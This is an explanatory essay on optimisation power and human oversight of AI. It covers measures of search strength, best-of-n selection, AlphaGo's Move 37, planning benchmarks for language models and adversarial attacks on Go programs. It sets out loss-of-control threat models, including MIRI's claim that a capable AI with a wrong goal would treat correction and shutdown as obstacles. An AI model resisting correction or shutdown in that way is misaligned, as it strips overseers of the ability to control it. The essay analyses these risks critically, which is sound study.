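# Optimisation Power and Human Judgement: Are Machines Better Optimisers, and What Follows for Control?

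## The claim that machines are better optimisers, and how optimisation is measured

An optimiser is a process that searches among possibilities for ones that score highly by some standard. A chess program looking for winning moves and a person comparing trains before a journey are both optimisers. Computers now outperform people at a growing number of such searches, and some researchers conclude that people will lose the ability to supervise them. Others reply that the advantage shrinks when a plan runs far into the future, that trained AI models do not pursue any one objective consistently, or that objectives set by people limit what a machine will do. The dispute is partly about how AI systems behave and partly about what "better at optimising" means, which people on both sides often leave vague.

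A delivery round illustrates most of the terms used here. A van leaves its depot with ten parcels for ten addresses. It can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders, which make up its plan space, the set of all action sequences open to an agent in a given situation. (A real driver could also leave late or go home, so the true space is larger.) A routing program searches these orders for one with a short driving time. Driving time is the program's objective, the standard it uses to score plans. The firm's owner wants parcels to arrive while customers are at home, and she wants the driver to have time for lunch. Driving time is therefore a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what she wants. Each morning a dispatcher checks the route, changes it if it sends the van past a school at half past eight, and can phone the driver to turn back. This is oversight, in which people check a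 machine's work and can correct or stop it.

With twenty addresses, the number of possible orders rises to about 2.4 billion billion. The dispatcher can still spot the school, but she has more trouble judging a route that merely looks odd, because there may be a good reason for it that she has missed, or the route may depend on a mistake in the map.

### The argument from better search to weaker control

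The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines search plan spaces better than people do, or soon will.
2. People cannot reliably judge plans that they could not have found themselves.
3. The objectives that people give to machines are imperfect, because they leave out or misstate part of what people want.
4. So human control over the results weakens as machines get better at searching.

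An imperfect objective does little harm while the search is weak, because the route comes out only slightly wrong and the dispatcher fixes it. A strong search is more likely to find plans on which the proxy and the real aim diverge. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. Even then, a competent checker could prevent the catastrophe, so the argument also needs the premise that people cannot judge what the machine proposes, and its conclusion does not follow if any premise is removed.

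The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the control of advanced AI for two decades, holds a strong version of this claim. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) bases the first premise on a track record in which computers, once they can do a task at all, soon do it far better than any person. One of its examples is the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days, without using any human games. MIRI then extends the pattern by citing Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook. Russell calls the world "a larger chess board", on which machines may one day make better moves than people because they use more information and look further ahead.

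On judging plans, MIRI argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, breaks down once people can no longer fully understand the proposed solutions or their long-term consequences. On objectives, it holds that hardly any goal is safe to give a sufficiently powerful optimiser, since developers cannot foresee the strategies it will find. MIRI also makes a claim outside the four steps, that developers do not know how to put a chosen goal into a model at all, and considers this more fundamental than the difficulty of choosing the right goal. It argues that a capable machine with a wrong goal would treat correction and shutdown as obstacles. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not intervene, and calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

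One can accept much of the reasoning and still give a much lower number than that. Russell says the primary concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", in a passage quoted on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Quality here means expected results under a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The function a designer writes down may not match human values. This version of the argument doesn't assume anything about how machines will feel about being switched off or how soon they will surpass people at everything.

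AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) reaches the same conclusion through delegation. If machines are much more competent than people at making decisions, people will hand them most decisions where competence matters, the machines will manoeuvre their way into making others, and people will lose control of the future. The same page also gives an obvious counterargument, that owning software far superior to oneself does not generally seem to disempower anyone. In the delivery firm, for example, the router orders stops better than any dispatcher in the country, and the owner still runs the firm. But she also knows by evening whether the parcels arrived, and she can go back to last year's program tomorrow. The counterargument shows that superior search is not enough to make people lose control, but it is less reassuring where bad results show up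 late or cannot be undone.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described programs that learned to play draughts. After ten to twenty hours of training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it, though it was clumsy in the endgame. Wiener's main worry was timing. Even if machines were no cleverer than people, they could act faster than people could understand what they were doing, so human criticism might come long after it was relevant. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time, but he lacked the information that would have shown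 him he needed to. Wiener compared him to a patient with sound muscles who falls over because he gets no signals about where his legs are.

Wiener therefore warned that we had better be sure the purpose put into the machine is the one we really desire, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". His warning concerns machines that we cannot effectively interfere with once they have started, because their action is too fast and irrevocable for us to have the data in time. If the dispatcher can watch the van and call it back, a badly chosen purpose wastes only an hour of diesel. Wiener also expected that the brain would remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, although that level would keep moving upwards. His argument therefore requires less than MIRI's, since it depends on machines being fast rather than generally superior, and it applies only where the delay between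 action and understanding is long.

### Optimisation power in bits

To say how much better one search is than another, one needs a unit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed one in two essays of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all possible outcomes from best to worst. Count those at least as good as the outcome achieved, and divide by the number of all outcomes. This gives the chance that a blind pick would have done as well or better. Optimisation power is the logarithm of that chance to base two, with the sign reversed:

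OP(x) = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as x)

Each halving of the share adds one bit. Suppose the van has a million possible plans and the program returns the tenth best. Ten of the million plans are at least as good as the one returned, a share of one in 100,000. Since log₂(100,000) is about 16.6, the program has achieved about 16.6 bits.

| Rank among a million plans | Share at least as good | Optimisation power |
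|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0001% | 19.9 bits |
| 10th | 0.001% | 16.6 bits |
| 1,000th | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |
| 500,000th | 50% | 1 bit |
| 1,000,000th | 100% | 0 bits |

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. The single best order of twenty stops, one in 2.4 billion billion, scores 61 bits. But zero is the score of the worst possible plan, and a plan picked at random from a large space scores 1.4 bits on average, so a score of one or two bits is no evidence that a planner does better than chance.

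Yudkowsky wanted to use the measure to make predictions. Someone who plays against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, can predict that it will win far more easily than she can predict its moves. In practice, *Optimization* calls something an optimiser when it is easier to predict from its goals than from its inner workings. Similarly, the dispatcher can be confident that her router will produce a short route tomorrow without knowing what the route will be. This is a concern for oversight because she can't foresee the route, and her confidence covers only the objective that the program scores.

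When outcomes are uncertain, *Measuring Optimization Power* applies the measure to plans instead of outcomes, counting how many plans have an expected utility at least as high as that of the chosen plan. This requires more information than a ranking of outcomes, because comparing uncertain plans depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

### The best of n random plans

One of the simplest optimisers draws n plans at random and keeps the best. Engineers use the same procedure, called best-of-n selection, with language models. The model writes n answers, a scoring program ranks them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

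The chance that at least one of n random draws lands in the top share s of plans is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For the top ten of a million, a thousand draws give a chance of about 1 per cent, and an even chance takes about 69,000 draws. A program that finds the tenth-best route every morning does about as well as the best of tens of thousands of random draws. When the plan space is large, the average optimisation power of the best of n draws is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / ln 2 bits, so drawing ten times as many plans adds only about 3.3 bits.

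One can also ask how far the selection has moved the spread of plans. The base distribution is the spread of outputs before any optimisation, and in this example every plan is equally likely under it. KL divergence measures the distance of the new distribution q from the base distribution p:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

In words, take each plan, ask how many times more likely the optimiser has made it, and average the logarithm of that ratio over the plans the optimiser picks. For best-of-n the result is at most

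ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the formula by placing every plan on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) by its position in the ranking, so that a blind draw is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The highest of n draws lies below a point u with probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, while the base density is 1. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the highest of n draws, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

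| Draws (n) | Average optimisation power | KL divergence, at most | Win rate against one blind draw, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 bits | 1.40 nats (2.0 bits) | 90.9% |
| 100 | 7.5 bits | 3.62 nats (5.2 bits) | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.8 bits | 5.91 nats (8.5 bits) | 99.9% |

A nat, the unit that natural logarithms give, is about 1.44 bits. For years researchers treated the formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad. Selection can at most make the good outcome certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when repeats are rare. If no output has a probability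 above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which for a hundred draws from a million equally likely routes is 0.02 nats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, confirmed the bound and derived similar ones for other measures of distance.

Beirami and colleagues also give the win rate, showing that the best of n draws beats a fresh draw from the base distribution at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This rate levels off early, so going from a hundred draws to a thousand adds less than one percentage point, while the divergence bound grows by more than three bits. Someone who judged the optimiser by how often its plans beat ordinary ones would conclude that the extra search had done almost nothing.

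*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a general definition of an optimiser that includes best-of-n. It defines an optimiser as a map that takes a power level k, a target and a starting distribution, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same, and as k grows without limit, the probability concentrates where the target is large. Power in this definition is an input to the optimiser, whereas Yudkowsky's bits measure the result afterwards. A search with high power can therefore score few bits if nearly every answer to the problem is equally good.

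### What the measure misses

The number of bits depends on how one counts the possibilities. Suppose the firm's software also lists, for every route, a version in which the van first drives a pointless hour around the ring road. The list doubles to two million plans, and the new ones are all terrible, so the tenth-best plan is still tenth but now scores 17.6 bits instead of 16.6, even though the router has not changed. *Measuring Optimization Power* acknowledges that the definition needs a measure over the outcomes, which someone has to supply.

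The choice of baseline matters most when comparing machines with people. People don't plan rounds by shuffling addresses, and a solution that anyone would call obvious can still be very improbable as a random draw. If one in fifty routes drawn up by experienced dispatchers is as good as the program's, the program scores 5.6 bits against dispatchers, regardless of its score against random plans. Most of the 16.6 bits it scores against random plans may come from things people also do, such as not crossing town between every two stops. A large score against random plans is therefore a poor measure of the gap between machines and people, which is the subject of the argument's first premise.

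Ranking solutions also leaves out how much better one is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) considers an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and says that such an AI is nothing to fear. A commenter replied that the small gain is a feature of the problem, not the AI. If half of all solutions already reach 99 per cent of the highest possible value, one bit is enough to get into that half, and a hundred more can add at most the last 1 per cent. I think the commenter is right about where the limit comes from, but the reply concedes the practical point that we can't tell from the number of bits how much is at stake.

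The measure also ignores the time and computation a search uses. A program that tries every order of ten stops finds the best one in well under a second and gets the same top score as the cleverest algorithm. With twenty stops, at a billion orders per second, it would need 77 years. Commenters under *How to measure optimisation power* disagreed about whether this is a flaw. Time does affect the score if there is a deadline, because an agent that has produced nothing by then scores zero, but the score then depends on the hardware and the deadline as well as the algorithm. Another commenter compared subtraction with finding values that make a long logical formula true. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, which gives both solvers the same number of bits, although a pocket calculator can do subtraction and nobody knows a fast general method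 for the other. Yudkowsky's own remedy, in *Optimization*, is to divide optimisation power by the resources used and call the quotient intelligence.

The measure also assumes that we know the optimiser's goal. If a coin is flipped thirty times, whatever pattern comes up scores 30 bits for anyone who wanted exactly that pattern. *Measuring Optimization Power* addresses this by accepting a goal only if stating it, along with the power behind it, shortens the description of what happens next. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) developed a separate measure for this question, which works with either a known utility function or a set of candidates.

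In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) listed the properties that a better formula should have to repair the neglect of value. It should change smoothly and ignore the arbitrary units and zero point of a utility function. It should be zero when expected utility stays the same and rise whenever expected utility rises. The score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its outcomes. They proved that any formula with all these properties is just expected utility, shifted and rescaled, so it adds nothing new.

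Yudkowsky's measure in bits avoids that result by violating some of the requirements, and a three-outcome example from the proof shows the drawback. In delivery terms, suppose three equally likely routes save 0, 30 and 40 minutes. One planner always saves 30 minutes, while another flips a coin between the best route and the worst.

| Planner | Average minutes saved | Yudkowsky's measure | Garrabrant's measure |
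|---|---|---|---|
| Blind pick among the three | 23.3 | 0.72 bits | 0 bits |
| Always the middle route | 30 | 0.58 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Coin flip between best and worst | 20 | 0.79 bits | −0.02 bits |

Yudkowsky's measure ranks the coin flipper first, although it does worse than a blind pick, and the most useful planner last. The final column follows a proposal by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel present as the most promising solution. The score is the smallest disturbance of the base distribution, in KL divergence, that would achieve an expected utility at least as high. Any disturbance beyond that minimum earns no credit. When expected utility falls, the score is minus the disturbance needed to get back to where one started. The proposal gives up only the averaging rule. It also takes the divergence from the base to the new distribution, the opposite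 direction from the best-of-n formula. For the best of a hundred draws, this raises the divergence from about 3.6 nats to about 94.

Two other proposed measures work less well. One weights each outcome by how far it lies above the worst outcome, so that large gains count for more. Its scores depend on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome can never happen. In the delivery example, adding an impossible disaster to the list of outcomes raises the best route's score from 0.81 bits to 1.58. Alex Altair's proposal divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the initial expected utility, so the result depends on where the zero of the utility scale is set. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took their results as evidence against the search for an information theory of optimisation, and said that utility functions may already be the right tool.

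### No free lunch

No choice of formula settles whether one optimiser is better than another in general, and a theorem explains why. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of plans and a finite set of possible costs. A problem is any function f that assigns a cost to each plan. A search algorithm inspects plans one at a time, never the same one twice, and uses the costs it has seen to choose where to look next. Let d be the sequence of costs it finds in m inspections. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

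Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over all possible problems f. Any measure of performance that depends only on the costs found has the same average for both algorithms. Hill climbing does no better than hill descending, and neither beats random search.

Suppose, for example, that three routes can each be fast or slow, which gives eight possible problems, and that an algorithm may inspect two of the routes. Whatever rule it follows, it finds at least one fast route in exactly six of the eight problems. No rule does better because, when every problem counts equally, the speeds already seen give no information about the remaining routes.

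The theorem has limits that matter when it is used in arguments about AI. It counts inspections but not computing time. It does not cover methods such as branch and bound, which discards whole families of routes when their first few stops already take too long. It also concerns averages, and Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm could beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose to it narrowly on many.

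Above all, nobody faces all possible problems with equal probability. Most of those problems are noise, with no relation between the score of a route and the score of the same route with two stops swapped. Wolpert and Macready accept this. In their account, performance depends on how well an algorithm is aligned with the problems it is used on, and years of work on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) have produced algorithms aligned with the cases that interest researchers. They caution that structure in the problems helps only if the algorithm reflects it.

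The theorem does not prove that general-purpose algorithms are impossible, though people often cite it as proof. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that a free lunch does exist if simpler problems are treated as more likely, but its algorithms with very good guarantees are computable only in the limit. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure and that neural networks have a built-in bias towards it. Both papers are about learning from examples rather than searching for plans, but the lesson applies to planning too. The theorem does not rule out a machine that is better than people at most real-world problems. It also applies to human judgement, which is itself a search procedure suited to some problems and not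 others.

The theorem does rule out the claim that machines are "fundamentally" better optimisers, with no class of problems specified. One can test a narrower claim, such as "This program finds shorter routes than experienced dispatchers, for twenty stops and one second of computing". The first premise of the loss-of-control argument needs a much wider class, one that includes scientific research, business and outmanoeuvring people who are trying to keep control. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and a simulator that can play millions of games overnight, but a plan to win over a government has none of these. MIRI thinks the difference favours the machine, because real life offers far more options than a chessboard and so more ways to surprise an opponent. But more options help the stronger searcher only if it can tell which of them would work, which a Go program can check using only the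 rules.

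## How machines and people search for plans

A Go program can test any sequence of moves against the rules, but it has time to test only a tiny fraction of them. A player in a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are 1,225 possible sequences over two turns and 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵, over ten. A computer that examined a billion sequences per second would need about a month to examine every ten-turn sequence and about 240 trillion years to examine every twenty-turn sequence. In general, b options at each of d turns give bᵈ sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, and at about 250 and 150 for Go. The number of possible games is then 124 digits long for chess and 360 for Go.

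Any practical planner, human or machine, therefore leaves almost all possible plans unexamined. It can consider fewer options at each turn, or stop after a few turns and estimate how good the resulting position is. Keeping only the five most promising of 35 moves cuts the number of ten-turn sequences to about 9.8 million, and also stopping after four turns leaves 625. But the planner then misses a winning move that it ranked sixth, so the quality of its search depends largely on how well it guesses what to skip.

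### Heuristic search

Heuristic search takes in a formal description of a problem and a heuristic, which is a quick estimate of how far a given state is from the goal. For the delivery van, the description lists the possible actions with their conditions and effects. Driving from the depot to the bakery, for instance, requires the van to be at the depot and leaves it at the bakery. The program works out which states each action leads to and keeps extending the most promising one, which is the one with the lowest value of

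f = g + w × h

where g is the cost so far, h is the estimated cost still to come, and w is a weight. Suppose a half-built northern route has used 30 minutes and has an estimated 40 to go, while a southern route has used 10 and has an estimated 55 to go. With w = 1, the program extends the southern route, because 65 is less than 70. With w = 2, it extends the northern one, because 110 is less than 120. A higher weight favours routes that look nearly finished, so the program usually finds a plan sooner, but often a worse one. With w = 1 the method is the algorithm A*, which returns the best plan there is if h never exceeds the true remaining cost.

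Fast Downward, a widely used planning program, combines two estimates of the distance left to the goal. One counts the landmarks still to reach, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point, such as each parcel being aboard the van. The other comes from solving an easier version of the problem in which no action undoes anything. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) uses a set-up in which the program first searches using only the estimated remaining distance, to find a plan quickly, and then runs weighted A* to improve that plan until time runs out.

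This kind of search mostly postpones unpromising branches instead of discarding them, so it will eventually find a plan if one exists and it doesn't run out of memory. The plan will work if the description of the problem is right. But someone has to write that description, and the search cannot take account of anything the description leaves out, such as a school.

### Tree search with learned evaluation

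Deep Blue searched chess positions with an evaluation function that people had written by hand. Nobody managed to write a comparably good one for Go, and until 2015 the best Go programs played at strong amateur level. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, learned its evaluations instead. Silver and his co-workers trained two kinds of neural network for it:

- The policy network takes in the board and returns a probability for every legal move. It learned from 30 million positions in games on an online Go server, until it could predict the expert's next move 57 per cent of the time.
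- The value network takes in the board and returns one number, its estimate of who will win. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that a stronger version of the policy network had played against itself. When the researchers used many positions from the same game, the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions.

AlphaGo combines the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through many simulated games. Each simulation has four steps:

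1. Starting from the current position, follow the tree downwards, always taking the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and u is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had few visits.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add the new position and let the policy network assign a probability P to each legal move there.
3. Evaluate the new position with the value network, and also by playing the game out to the end with a fast, crude policy. Average the two results.
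4. Add the result to the average Q of every move on the path.

When time runs out, the program plays the move that it has visited most often. The bonus is

u = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The formula shows how the pruning works. If the policy network gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, its bonus after 10,000 visits to the position is only 0.01c, and the search will probably ignore it. After a million visits the bonus is 0.1c, and the search may try the move after all.

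Silver and his co-workers also had a policy network that had improved further through self-play and beat the human-imitating one in more than 80 per cent of games. Yet the search, which uses a policy network to pick out moves worth examining, worked better with the human-imitating one. They suggest this is because people choose from a diverse range of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on the single best one.

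The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A larger version then beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game Go match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game, played on 10 March (Google, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016), was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side facing the centre. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an account in which David Silver recalls that Go teachers allow this kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had misplaced the stone.

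Lucas Baker was explaining the game to colleagues at DeepMind's London office. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, remembers that Baker was briefly lost for words and that the group spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan might be. Fan Hui, who had spent months advising the team, was puzzled too, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with those already on the board. Hassabis (2026), who heads DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

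Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Rarity is not evidence of quality, since many terrible moves are even rarer. Move 37 is striking because a program that had started by imitating people chose a move that people almost never play, and the choice was a good one. But Lee also played a very unlikely move in the fourth game. Google DeepMind gives his Move 78 the same odds, and it helped him to his only win of the match.

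The experts' reaction to the move matters more for the argument about control than the move itself. Some of the best judges in the world could not tell whether the move was brilliant or a blunder when they saw it, and the dispatcher has the same difficulty with an odd-looking route. In Go, the result settled the question the same afternoon, and a mistake would have lost one game. Players also learned from the machines afterwards. Silver says that the move is now part of Go knowledge and that professionals study openings AlphaGo Zero invented. Lanctot points to a 2023 paper which found that human play has improved since.

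Results from other games suggest that this is not peculiar to Go. Dharna and colleagues describe how the program Libratus beat top professionals in 2017 at poker, where opponents' cards are hidden, with bets many times the size of the pot. Strong players had associated such bets with bad play. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without talking, the program Diplodocus once gave up its entire homeland, reconquered it later and finished in an extremely strong position. Markus Zijlstra, an expert who played against it, adopted some of its ideas but not its full opening as Germany. The opening relies on France not attacking, and he hated throwing away a good game, even though he suspected that the opening would raise his average result. The difference is partly one of objectives and not of search, because the program maximised its average result while Zijlstra also cared about avoiding bad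 ones.

### Language models that plan in text

A reasoning language model writes its search out as text. It can take in a problem in almost any form, including ordinary English with details missing. Before answering, it generates a long working-out in which it may try a step, keep track of what has changed, find a mistake and start again. It prunes the search using its learned probabilities for the next piece of text, so it never writes down most of the possible steps. The procedure does not guarantee that the steps in its plan are legal, or that it will find a plan when one exists.

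Until recently, language models planned badly. Goebel and Zips tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on 93 problems from old planning competitions. The two best models each solved 59, while Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved 91. The problems had been public for years, so the models may have solved some of them from memory.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) reports a harder and cleaner test. The researchers took eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, running a lift and delivering packages, and generated 45 new tasks of each kind. The tasks went up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps, whereas an earlier standard test stopped at five blocks and 16 steps. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program called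 VAL checked every plan. For comparison, three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The researchers then replaced every name in the tasks with random letters, which does not affect a classical planner but prevents a language model from using the words' meaning.

| Solver | Tasks solved, of 360 | With names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
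| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The rise from 0 to 245 tasks solved is the most important result, and it overturns the older claim that language models cannot plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, is less solid. The model did better on four kinds of problem and worse on the other four. It owes its lead to Childsnack, a sandwich-making problem with repetitive steps, where it solved 44 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. It solved only 16 of the tasks that involved coordinating planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Someone who knew in advance which of the three classical planners suited each kind of problem would have solved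 253 tasks, more than any model.

With scrambled names, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised the underlying problem from its structure alone, so memory may still have helped. But it never recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, and on those it solved only seven fewer tasks than with the original names. It also wrote much longer reasoning when the names were scrambled, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (fragments of words). This is roughly what one would expect if a search lost some of its guidance and had to examine more possibilities.

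Language models need far more computing resources than classical planners. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. According to Corrêa and colleagues, language models use orders of magnitude more energy and take orders of magnitude longer. A language model would be a strange choice for a firm with a well-described routing problem. Its advantage is that nobody has to write the formal description first.

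The test counted any valid plan as a success, however wasteful. In the block problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the target from scratch, which works but can take many unnecessary steps. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues report that classical planners keep a decisive advantage at it. The study had no human participants, so its results can be used to compare two kinds of machine search, but not to compare either with an experienced dispatcher.

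### How people plan

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether experts look further ahead than beginners or merely recognise good positions faster. Chess is too complicated for precise measurement, and most laboratory tasks are too simple to need deep planning. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a game of intermediate complexity, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and try to get four in a row.

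The researchers modelled each player as a heuristic search. The model scores a position by counting simple patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It extends the line of play that looks best for both sides and drops branches with low scores. It also misses some patterns at random, to imitate lapses of attention. The researchers adjusted the search size, the pruning and the rate of oversights to fit a given player's choices. The model then predicted about 41 per cent of that player's other moves exactly, and observers who tried to tell its games from human ones were right only 55 per cent of the time. Players also tended to look at the squares that the model's search examined.

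The best fit gave a planning depth of four to six moves, counting both players' moves. From an empty board there are 1.4 billion sequences of six moves, so people who look that far are skipping nearly all of them. The estimated depth may be too high. It is higher than players' own reports and some earlier estimates, and it falls when the model stops searching once more searching is unlikely to change its decision. The researchers think people plan the first few moves concretely and the later ones only loosely.

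Thirty people then played over five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points. On the Elo scale, a 230-point lead means winning about 79 per cent of games. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version. In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They searched deeper when they had more time but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

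The results don't settle the old argument in favour of search. More skilled players also remembered the game's important patterns better, which may be how they examine more positions in the same time. Four-in-a-row also has few patterns to learn. Gobet and Waters (2023) call it relatively simple in *Searching for answers*, their reply to the study, and van Opheusden and his co-workers themselves expect specialised knowledge to matter more in chess and Go. Whichever matters more, a person sees a position as familiar patterns, follows a few lines of play for a few moves, and chooses a move with a rough idea of what should follow.

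### Hardware and method

AlphaGo resembles that description more than Deep Blue does. Against Fan Hui, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Silver and his co-workers say that it made up for this by choosing positions more intelligently and judging them more precisely, an approach they call "perhaps closer to how humans play". Without any search, a policy network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games for every move.

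In tests, extra hardware also improved AlphaGo's play, but the gain was small compared with what the networks added. The larger version ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, while the single-machine version used 48 and 8. With more than twenty times the hardware, the larger version won 77 per cent of the games between them, an advantage of slightly less than one amateur rank. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing games out with the strongest policy network, and used one 15,000th of the computation.

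The method itself depends on hardware, so the two can't be cleanly separated. AlphaGo improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, more than any person could play. Training KataGo, a later Go program, took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. A trained network can then run on any number of machines, while every human expert has to learn from the beginning. A program can also store a tree of a million positions without losing any.

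The distinction affects how long a machine's advantage lasts. People can adopt a machine's ideas, as Go professionals did with AlphaGo's openings. They cannot adopt its speed or memory, and the four-in-a-row players who had four times as long for each move did not play better. The dispatcher can learn to judge a machine's plans if they are good because of an idea that someone can explain, but she may not be able to if they are good because the program compared ten million alternatives.

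### Where superhuman Go programs fail

A program can beat every human and still be far from perfect. Earlier computer proofs of perfect play cover Go boards with at most 30 intersections, according to *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), while a full board has 361. Strong Go programs must therefore have weaknesses, and the question was whether anyone could find them with little effort.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not look inside it. Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules for computer Go. A simple rule about passing stopped this attack.

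The researchers then trained a new attacker against the corrected program, and this exposed a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounds it, and KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, it lost 72 per cent of the time.

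The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it isn't a good Go player and loses to human amateurs. No single ranking by strength can describe these results, and KataGo's record against people didn't reveal the weakness. The same attack worked on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out by hand.

KataGo's developer responded by adding games that start from such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds of training, each against newer attackers. The other replaced its neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the weakness. The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already faced, but less well against new ones. When the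 defended programs searched 65,536 positions per move, far more than the 64 KataGo needs to be superhuman, new attackers won 56 per cent of games against KataGo's own updated version, 42 per cent against the version with nine rounds of training, and 78 per cent against the vision transformer.

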